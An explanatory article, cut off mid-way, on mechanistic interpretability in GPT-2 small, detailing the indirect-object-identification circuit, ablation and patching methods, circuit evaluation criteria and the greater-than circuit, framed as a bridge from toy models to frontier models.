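# Circuits in GPT-2 small as a bridge between toy models and frontier models

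## What is being compared: toy models, GPT-2 small and frontier models

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their motive was safety. Developers keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in models they trained years earlier, and a readable account of the computation might explain such problems or even allow people to anticipate them. Modern language models are far too large to read this way all at once, so the group proposed starting with the simplest possible models and working upward.

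Some researchers have reverse-engineered toy models, which are tiny networks trained on artificial puzzles. Others have traced parts of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which learned from real web text but is very small by present standards. In the best-known case, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They offered the result as a bridge between exact accounts of small models and vague accounts of large ones. It is an open question whether training on real text makes a small model's internal mechanisms better evidence about large models than a toy model's are, or whether both fail in the same ways.

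### How GPT-2 small turns text into a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. According to Hugging Face's model page, *GPT-2*, it has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it accepts up to 1,024 tokens of input.

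For every token in the input, GPT-2 small holds a list of 768 numbers. The list begins as a code for the token and its position. Each of the twelve layers then reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can read whatever an earlier layer wrote there, unless some layer cancels it.

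Each layer has twelve attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes how much weight to give each token so far and, separately, what to read from those tokens and write at the current position. On the example sentence, a head working at the final "to" might put most of its weight on "Mary" and write a vector that raises the score of "Mary" in the output. The model has 144 heads in all, labelled by layer and number, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero. MLPs have been harder to understand than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them in their main experiments, although they found that GPT-2 small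 cannot do the name task at all when every MLP after the first layer is removed.

At the end, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is approximately a sum of contributions from the individual components. The sum is approximate because the rescaling depends on the whole residual stream, so the contributions are not strictly independent. A head's direct contribution to "Mary" is the dot product of its output with the vector the model uses to score "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that more careful approximations were complicated and gave similar results, so they used the unscaled dot products.

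A head's direct contribution can also be a poor guide to its importance. A head in layer 7 may write nothing that resembles a name and still determine the answer by changing where a head in layer 9 attends.

### The name task and its score

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. In the example, Mary is the indirect object (IO) and the right answer. John is the subject (S), and his name occurs twice, at positions labelled S1 and S2. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, each a single token. The two names open the sentence in either order, so a rule such as "copy the first name" would not work.

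The main measure of success was the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. It is positive when the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives some probability to words other than the two names.

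The subtraction cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name next, and leaves only the model's preference between the two. The measure therefore doesn't detect changes in whatever it cancels. A damaged model that no longer predicted a name at all could still have a normal logit difference.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

One can draw a transformer as a graph, with heads and MLPs as the nodes and the flow of information between them as the edges. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI contains 26 of the 144 heads. Many of these heads matter only at particular tokens, so by the researchers' count the circuit includes only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

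The natural test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name. But there are several ways to switch off a component such as head 9.6, which on the example sentence attends mostly to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but it is crude because zero is not a natural "off" value for a head. Later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset, and without it they malfunction for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also warns that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur when the model runs normally.

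Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues built their set from the same templates but with three different names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Averaged over many such sentences, the output of head 9.6 no longer identifies a particular name, though it may still indicate that some name belongs there. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the general rule that mean ablation deletes information that varies across the reference set and keeps information that is constant across it. The choice of set therefore matters. If the researchers had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the ablation would have kept the fact that one name is repeated, which is half the solution, because it is true of all those sentences.

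Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the output it produced on another sentence, such as the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The experimenter repeats this with many sentences and averages the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from mean ablation, which averages the activations first and measures the damage once. The two methods can give different results when the network's later layers are nonlinear.

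Activation patching is even more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. In the present example, we choose a second sentence that differs in one respect: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is now "John". We run the model on this sentence and save the output of every head. We then run the model on the original sentence, but replace the output of head 9.6 with the saved one, and measure the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If the difference drops sharply, the head was carrying information that distinguishes the two sentences. Repeating this for the other 143 heads shows which ones are relevant.

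Researchers can also reverse the procedure by running the altered sentence and inserting activations from the original, to see which ones bring "Mary" back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that inserting altered activations into the original run (noising) shows which components the model needs, whereas inserting original activations into the altered run (denoising) shows which are enough to restore the behaviour. If two heads must both work to produce the right answer, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing. If either head is enough on its own, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does no harm, so a researcher who tried nothing else would conclude that neither mattered. GPT-2 small contains heads of this sort, which take over copying the name when the usual heads are disabled.

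Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two sentences. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" exposes heads that track which name is the indirect object. It misses a head that registers only that somebody is receiving something, because that head does the same thing in both runs. Wang and colleagues also devised a narrower version, path patching, which lets the inserted activation affect only a chosen later component and keeps the other heads frozen at their original values. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

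*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls these interventions the backbone of mechanistic interpretability. It also lists choices that change the results but that researchers often leave unstated, including the replacement value, the metric and the reference set.

### Three rungs of a ladder

The simplest models in this comparison are algorithmic toys, small networks trained only on an artificial task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap round to 0 at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network converts the numbers *a* and *b* into angles, combines the angles, and scores each candidate answer *c* with a sum of terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). Here *w* takes a few values (five in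 their main network), and the terms all peak together only at the right answer. They claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes modular addition in those terms, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings produce different circuits for the same task. The task has only 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

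GPT-2 small sits between toy models and frontier models. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nobody designed it to resolve indirect objects; it learned to do so while being trained to predict the next word. Anyone can download the weights and inspect or alter every activation, but the model is not fully open because OpenAI never released the training text. The model is small enough for some exhaustive experiments. A researcher can ablate each of the 144 heads in turn, and then each of the 10,296 pairs. Testing all larger combinations quickly becomes impractical. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues, who wanted to test their circuit under every possible removal, tested only a sample.

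For frontier models, usable figures come from the large models with published weights. Kimi announced K3 in 2026 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its blocks, called "experts". According to Kimi's model summary, 16 of the 896 experts and 104 billion parameters are active for each token. K3 is not an outlier, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token.

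| | Modular-addition toy | GPT-2 small | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | a little over 200,000 (worked out from its dimensions) | 124 million | 2.8 trillion (104 billion active) |
| Layers | 1 | 12 | 93 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 12 | 96 |
| Numbers held per token | 128 | 768 | 7,168 |
| Input | pairs of numbers below 113 | English web text | text, images and video |

By this count GPT-2 small has roughly 550 times as many parameters as the toy, and K3 has more than 22,000 times as many as GPT-2 small, so on a logarithmic scale GPT-2 small is closer to the toy than to K3. If only active parameters are counted, the gap between GPT-2 small and K3 falls to about 840-fold, which puts GPT-2 small near the midpoint. The models also differ in architecture. K3 uses a newer mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of its 93 layers, so a "head" in K3 is not quite the same thing as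 a "head" in GPT-2 small. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

### Why the comparison matters for safety

Safety training today usually rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, observe that this can produce good behaviour without guaranteeing anything about the reasoning behind it. Researchers therefore hope to look inside a large model and detect dangerous computation directly, before it shows in the model's behaviour. That hope rests partly on methods tried out on small models, where researchers can check a proposed mechanism by brute force. They have no such check for a model of K3's size. If a method misleads them in GPT-2 small, they have a fair chance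 of noticing, but in a frontier model the same error could be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

The argument that anything learned from small models will carry over to larger ones relies on what Sawant and Krejčí call the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Without it, they argue, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed, since each network might solve the same task in its own way. This seems too strong, because a method could carry over even where the circuits do not. Still, the hypothesis shows why real text might matter. GPT-2 small and K3 were both trained on human language, with its names, pronouns and repetitions, while the modular-addition network was not. GPT-2 small is therefore closer to K3 in its training data, but it is much harder to call the two networks similar when they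 differ in size by four orders of magnitude.

GPT-2 small learned from the open web, but the IOI experiments tested it on fifteen sentence templates. A model trained on natural text can therefore still be studied in conditions close to a toy model's.

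## How GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object

Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small finds the right name roughly by discarding the repeated one and keeping the other. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Other heads move that information to the final "to", where it makes a last group of heads attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" into the output.

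The table lists the 26 heads in the order they act. S1+1 is the token after the subject's first occurrence ("went" in the example), and END is the last token of the prompt.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mostly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 | record at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
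| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | copy names if the name movers are removed |

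Wang and colleagues give the total as 28 in the abstract on the ICLR conference's website, but the full paper lists 26.

### What the circuit is meant to explain

The places and objects in the templates come from a list of about 20 common words. Each is a single token, as are the names, so sentences built on the same template line up position by position. The ablations depend on this alignment because Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over the three-name sentences of one template at a time. Averaging across templates would have mixed verbs with conjunctions at the same position, and the ablation would then have damaged the model's handling of grammar as well as names.

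The intact model ranks IO above S in 99.3% of sentences, but this does not guarantee that it will write IO next. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small continue 300 prompts of this kind and counted a success only if its first word was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7%. Most of the failures occurred when the object given was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, and on only 19 of the other 255. Many of these failures may not involve the wrong name at all, because "gave the keys to" leads naturally to "the". The circuit explains how the model ranks Mary above John, but it does not explain why the model predicts a name in the first place.

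### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues started from the logits and looked for the heads that affect them directly. They measured these direct effects with path patching. For head 9.9, this takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a sentence with three names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence about Mary and John and save every head's output.
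3. Run the original sentence again with every head held at its saved original output, except 9.9, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Let the MLPs recompute as usual. Record what arrives at the chosen target, in this case the final residual stream.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only the target with the recorded value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

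No other head's output can change in the third run, so the change in head 9.9 reaches the target only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The fourth run adds little when the target is the final residual stream, because only the conversion to logits remains. It matters when the target is the input to another head, because that head's changed output then affects the rest of the model. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

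They patched each head at the final "to" and found that only a few, all in the last layers, had large direct effects on the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered it sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put an average of 0.59 of their attention on IO. The more attention a head gave a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's score (the correlation was above 0.81). This suggests that the heads copy the names they attend to, but within one kind of sentence the correlation could also reflect something else that varies with attention. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the heads' weights more directly. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and converted the result into logits. This simulates the head attending only to that name.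 The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the name's score. When the researchers flipped the sign of the weights and repeated the copying test, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads, despite working against the right answer, help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

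### The heads that steer the name movers

The name movers would copy "John" just as readily if they attended to it, so which name they copy depends on where they attend. An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from the residual stream at each earlier position. The scaled dot product of query and key determines how much attention the earlier position gets. The head then reads a third vector, the value, from the positions it attends to. An earlier head can therefore influence a name mover through the name mover's queries, keys or values.

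Wang and colleagues concentrated on the queries. The values seemed to need no explanation, because the name movers copy. The keys seemed unlikely to contain much about the task, because GPT-2 small processes text from left to right and nothing up to "Mary" indicates that she will receive the drink. However, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) found that the part of the residual stream that 9.9 uses as a key cleanly separates names from other words, and that very early heads contribute to it at the IO token. So the keys mark "Mary" and "John" as names, and the query at "to" has to distinguish between them.

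Wang and colleagues used path patching into the name movers' queries to identify heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four S-inhibition heads because these normally suppress attention to the subject. At the final "to", the four heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, the second "John".

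### Two signals, one for position and one for the name

An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the subject by passing on either the subject's name ("avoid John") or the position where the subject first appeared ("avoid the second of the two names"). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. Both signals lead to the same answer in an ordinary sentence, so the researchers constructed sentences in which the two lead to different answers. They ran the model on such a sentence, saved the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads and inserted them into a run on the original sentence.

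Suppose that the saved outputs come from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". John is still the repeated name, so the token signal is right for the original sentence. But he now comes first, so the position signal tells the name movers to avoid the first name, which in the original is Mary. With random names in the same places, the position signal is right and the token signal is irrelevant. There are six combinations in all. Writing *P* for the position signal (1 if right, −1 if inverted) and *T* for the token signal (1 if right, 0 if irrelevant, −1 if inverted), the researchers found that

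logit difference ≈ 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*

| Source of the inserted outputs | *P* | *T* | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave (the original) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John gave | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice gave | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
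| Mary and John … Mary gave | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

For the intact sentence, the formula gives 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30, against a measured 3.55. With both signals inverted, it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16. The model then prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although only the output of four heads has changed. The position signal contributes more than twice as much as the token signal, so inverting it alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. Inverting only the token signal weakens the model's preference for the right name but does not reverse it.

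Wang and colleagues report that the formula's average error is 7% of the baseline. The errors are systematic, since all six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding 0.28 to the formula as a constant would cut the average error to about 0.10. This constant would represent a slight preference for the right name that does not depend on either signal.

The experiment shows that the position signal matters but not how the model represents position. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to encode mainly the distance between S1 and S2. Lengthening the start of the sentence had made no difference, which counted against absolute position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations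 as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. At the second "John", three features in layer 5 noticeably affected the logit difference. All three seemed to indicate whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

Kissane and colleagues then tested this without the autoencoder. In the original run, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from sentences that had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between S1 and S2. Only the repeated name's position relative to "and" stayed the same, yet 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against a baseline of zeroing those outputs. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", just 43% remained. The first result rules out distance as the main cue. The second shows that the model isn't simply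 counting names, although the remaining 43% suggests that "and" is not its only cue.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, examined the same signal where the name movers receive it. They split each S-inhibition head's output weights into 64 one-dimensional channels and found that one or two channels matched the query weights of name mover 9.9 far better than the others. Deleting the best-matched channel generally reduced 9.9's preference for IO over S1 by 7–14%, though in head 7.3 it had little effect. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its channel and varied its size and sign. Head 9.9 avoided the first name in the sentence at one end of the range and the second name at the other. This is good evidence that the position signal works independently of the names, because the inserted vector came from the model's weights and contained no information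 about Mary or John. The experiment doesn't show whether the signal marks the first name or the name before "and", since they are the same name in these sentences.

### The heads that find the repetition

The S-inhibition heads act at the final "to" and attend to S2, but the position signal is about S1. They must therefore read information about S1 that earlier heads have written at S2. To find those earlier heads, Wang and colleagues patched the paths from each one into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four heads had a clearly larger effect than the rest, and they locate S1 in two different ways.

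Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. The researchers called them duplicate token heads and tested them on random sequences of tokens, which have no grammar to rely on. The heads still attended strongly to an earlier copy of the current token.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Elhage and colleagues had already described this pattern and called such heads induction heads. When a sequence A B has appeared earlier and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token. A previous token head records at B that the preceding token was A, and when A returns, the induction head attends to the position with that record. In the example, heads 2.2 and 4.11 record at "went" that "John" came before it. Wang and colleagues found these two heads by path patching into the induction heads'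 keys at "went" (position S1+1). On random sequences repeated twice, 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads, and 5.5 and 6.9 behaved as induction heads should.

GPT-2 small contains other induction heads, including 5.1, which is not in the circuit. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly responds when at least two tokens in a row repeat, whereas 5.5 responds strongly to a single repeated token. In the IOI sentences, usually only the name repeats, which may be why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 is not.

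An ordinary induction head would make the model more likely to predict "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help identify who gets the drink. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the position signal comes from these early heads by replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name first appeared in the other position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore reach the S-inhibition heads some other way, most simply from "John" at S2, which they already attend to.

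This part of the circuit is less well tested than the name movers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked whether the duplicate token heads' weights compare tokens as they supposed, or investigated how an induction head's output serves as a pointer. The researchers included three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, because these affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but the three heads spread their attention over several tokens and the researchers described them as "fuzzy".

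Franco and Crovella later provided a partial check on the whole diagram by tracing the circuit from a single run on each of 256 sentences, without ablating heads or inserting activations from other sentences. They broke each name mover's attention score into a sum of 64 terms, kept the few large positive ones and identified the earlier heads that supplied them. They then repeated the procedure on those heads. After they narrowed the trace to its most frequent connections, it contained 69% of the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to that circuit. Both methods found the same main classes of heads and connections, but they differed on which other heads to include.

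### How well the circuit accounts for the model

Finding some heads that matter does not show that there are no others, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let *M* be the full model and *C* the circuit. To run *C* alone, they mean-ablate every head outside it. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference over IOI sentences when *C* runs alone, and let *C* \ *K* be the circuit with a set of heads *K* also removed.

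A circuit is faithful if |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. Later researchers have disputed this figure.

A circuit can be faithful and still be missing parts. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer if either one works. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other. Completeness is meant to catch this by requiring |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| to be small for every subset *K* of the circuit. If *K* is the one mechanism in the circuit, removing it leaves the circuit empty, but the full model still answers correctly using the other mechanism, so the gap is large.

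The minimality criterion tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head *v*, there must be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* after *K* makes a large difference, meaning that |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. The set *K* is needed because removing a redundant head may have no visible effect until its duplicates are gone. For instance, with 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 already removed, removing induction head 5.5 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. The absolute value allows for heads that work against the answer, such as 10.7, whose removal raises the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07 when 11.10 is already gone. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, at 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing backup head 9.0 changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, just enough to pass.

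Completeness was much harder to satisfy. Since the researchers could not test all the subsets, they tried ten random ones and then each class of heads in turn. The circuit and the model stayed close in all these tests. The researchers then searched for subsets that would produce a large gap. They built *K* one head at a time, at each step adding whichever of a few randomly drawn candidates most increased the difference between circuit and model. Some of the resulting sets produced gaps as large as 3.09 logits, nearly the model's entire logit difference. One such set consists of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous token head 2.2. Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets have in common, so it is unclear what the circuit is missing.

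A simpler circuit also makes the 87% less impressive. The researchers built a "naive" circuit from 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, using the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, and two each of the induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. This is probably because the naive circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. Faithfulness is therefore no reason to prefer the larger circuit, but completeness is a partial one. When heads were removed at random or by class, the naive circuit diverged from the model while the full circuit stayed close to it. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both did about equally badly.

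### Sentences designed to mislead the model

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model identifies the indirect object by detecting that the other name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, as in "Then, Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject instead, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

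| Prompt | Logit difference | Probability of IO | S ranked above IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating IO raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. The model did slightly better on control sentences that were just as long and distracting than it did on the original sentences, so the added length and distraction did not cause the increase.

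This prediction came true, but it is weaker evidence for the 26-head circuit than it may seem, because someone could think of the test knowing only that the model relies on repetition, and nothing about particular heads. Wang and colleagues conceded that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The model also still prefers the right name in more than three-quarters of the misleading sentences, where a mechanism that only discarded repeated names would have none left to choose. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which never happens in the sentences they had used to find the circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two, while 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly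 to "John", which may explain why the model's performance does not collapse.

### What the researchers could not explain

Leaving the MLPs out of the circuit is a large omission. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model gives the wrong name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues regarded this layer as an extension of the embedding, the vector the model first assigns to each token. Removing any one of the later MLPs does little, but removing all of them lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so tests that remove one component at a time apparently reveal almost nothing about what these layers do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports, without explaining why, that the later MLPs still make no significant individual contribution after further training on the IOI task.

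Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Path patching found no head with a significant direct effect on the queries these heads compute at the final "to". Franco and Crovella's trace suggests one possible input, head 2.8, which is not in the original circuit. It attends to the verb of giving and feeds into head 8.6.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, have since developed a method that takes each case in which a head attends strongly to a token and finds a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would make that attention collapse. It then does the same for the heads that supplied those contributions. The researchers had a language model write a short description of each contribution. For 63% of those in GPT-2 small, the description fitted the text that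 most strongly activated the contribution better than it fitted random text, which is a modest standard for an explanation. The traces differ depending on which name comes first, as do the circuits in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024). Wang and colleagues used both name orders but averaged over them, so their single diagram may combine two somewhat different mechanisms.

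## Other behaviours traced in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' account of IOI left out the MLPs and covered only fifteen sentence templates. Later research filled some of these gaps. One group traced a task in which the MLPs do most of the computation, another studied a single attention head on ordinary web text, and a third found a type of head in GPT-2 small and looked for it in much larger models.

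### Greater-than

A sensible way to finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is with any two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated sentences of this kind from one template, 120 nouns and 768 start years. They chose years that GPT-2 small reads as two tokens, such as "17" and "32", so that the model needs only one more token to complete the sentence. Writing *s* for the last two digits of the start year and *p*(*y*) for the probability of ending *y*, their main score was

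probability difference = Σ *p*(*y*) over *y* > *s*, minus Σ *p*(*y*) over *y* ≤ *s*

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the researchers checked how sharply the probability rises at the start year. The difference *p*(*s* + 1) − *p*(*s* − 1) averaged 6.0%, which shows that the model uses the start year.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching with sentences in which the start year ended in "01". When patched, a component that normally makes years after 32 more likely does the same for years after 01, many of which are wrong, so the score falls. The researchers first patched each component's direct path to the logits, then worked backwards to a circuit of seven attention heads and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11.

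The heads attend from the final "17" to "32" and write a vector that raises the score of "32" itself. Two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads from the IOI circuit, and they seem to perform induction here too, since "17" occurred earlier and was followed by "32". The circuit also includes 5.1, the induction head that the IOI circuit does not use, which makes sense because the whole phrase "the year 17" repeats here.

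If the heads worked alone, the model would tend to repeat the start year. The MLPs turn "32" into "more than 32". Hanna and colleagues converted each MLP's output into logits and found that MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, while MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next fifty years. MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through the other MLPs lowered it by 39%. MLP 10 relies more on its direct path, where patching lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its paths through other MLPs.

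None of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons can do the comparison alone. Each neuron writes a fixed vector and varies only its strength, so it boosts the same ending years whatever the start year, but the correct cutoff depends on the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of this cutoff, and that adding more neurons sharpens it.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers fed the normal sentence only along the circuit's paths and the "01" sentence everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6%.

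It is still unclear how the MLPs make the comparison. The years lie in numerical order in the MLPs' inputs, much as numbers do in toy networks trained on modular addition, but the model does not seem to rely on this ordering. Removing the ordered dimensions changed little. Even after the researchers erased all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference was still 64.7%.

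The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a prompt about a price range. On a bare list of rising years, it recovered only 67.8% until the researchers added MLP 7 and two more heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it doesn't use the circuit and repeats "32". Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. Their results are compatible with a lookup table that switches on when a prompt resembles a range.

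More recent analyses broadly support this account but haven't explained the comparison itself. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that training GPT-2 small further on the task preserved a similar circuit and strengthened it. The full model's probability difference rose to 95%, and the circuit alone reached 84%. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) divides the MLPs into 9,208 smaller units and ranks them by their contribution to greater-than. A language model described the text that most activated some of the leading units. It linked the top unit in layer 10 to numbers and years, but those in layers 6 and 8 to text ranging from quantities to punctuation.

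*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) examines DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2 small that has no layers 9 to 11. DistilGPT-2 kept 87.7% of the greater-than performance but lost the IOI circuit entirely. The study's list of greater-than heads differs from the one in Hanna and colleagues' main diagram, so it cannot show which of their components survived. The results suggest that a model can perform the comparison without the late layers that perform most of it in GPT-2 small.

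### Copy suppression in head 10.7

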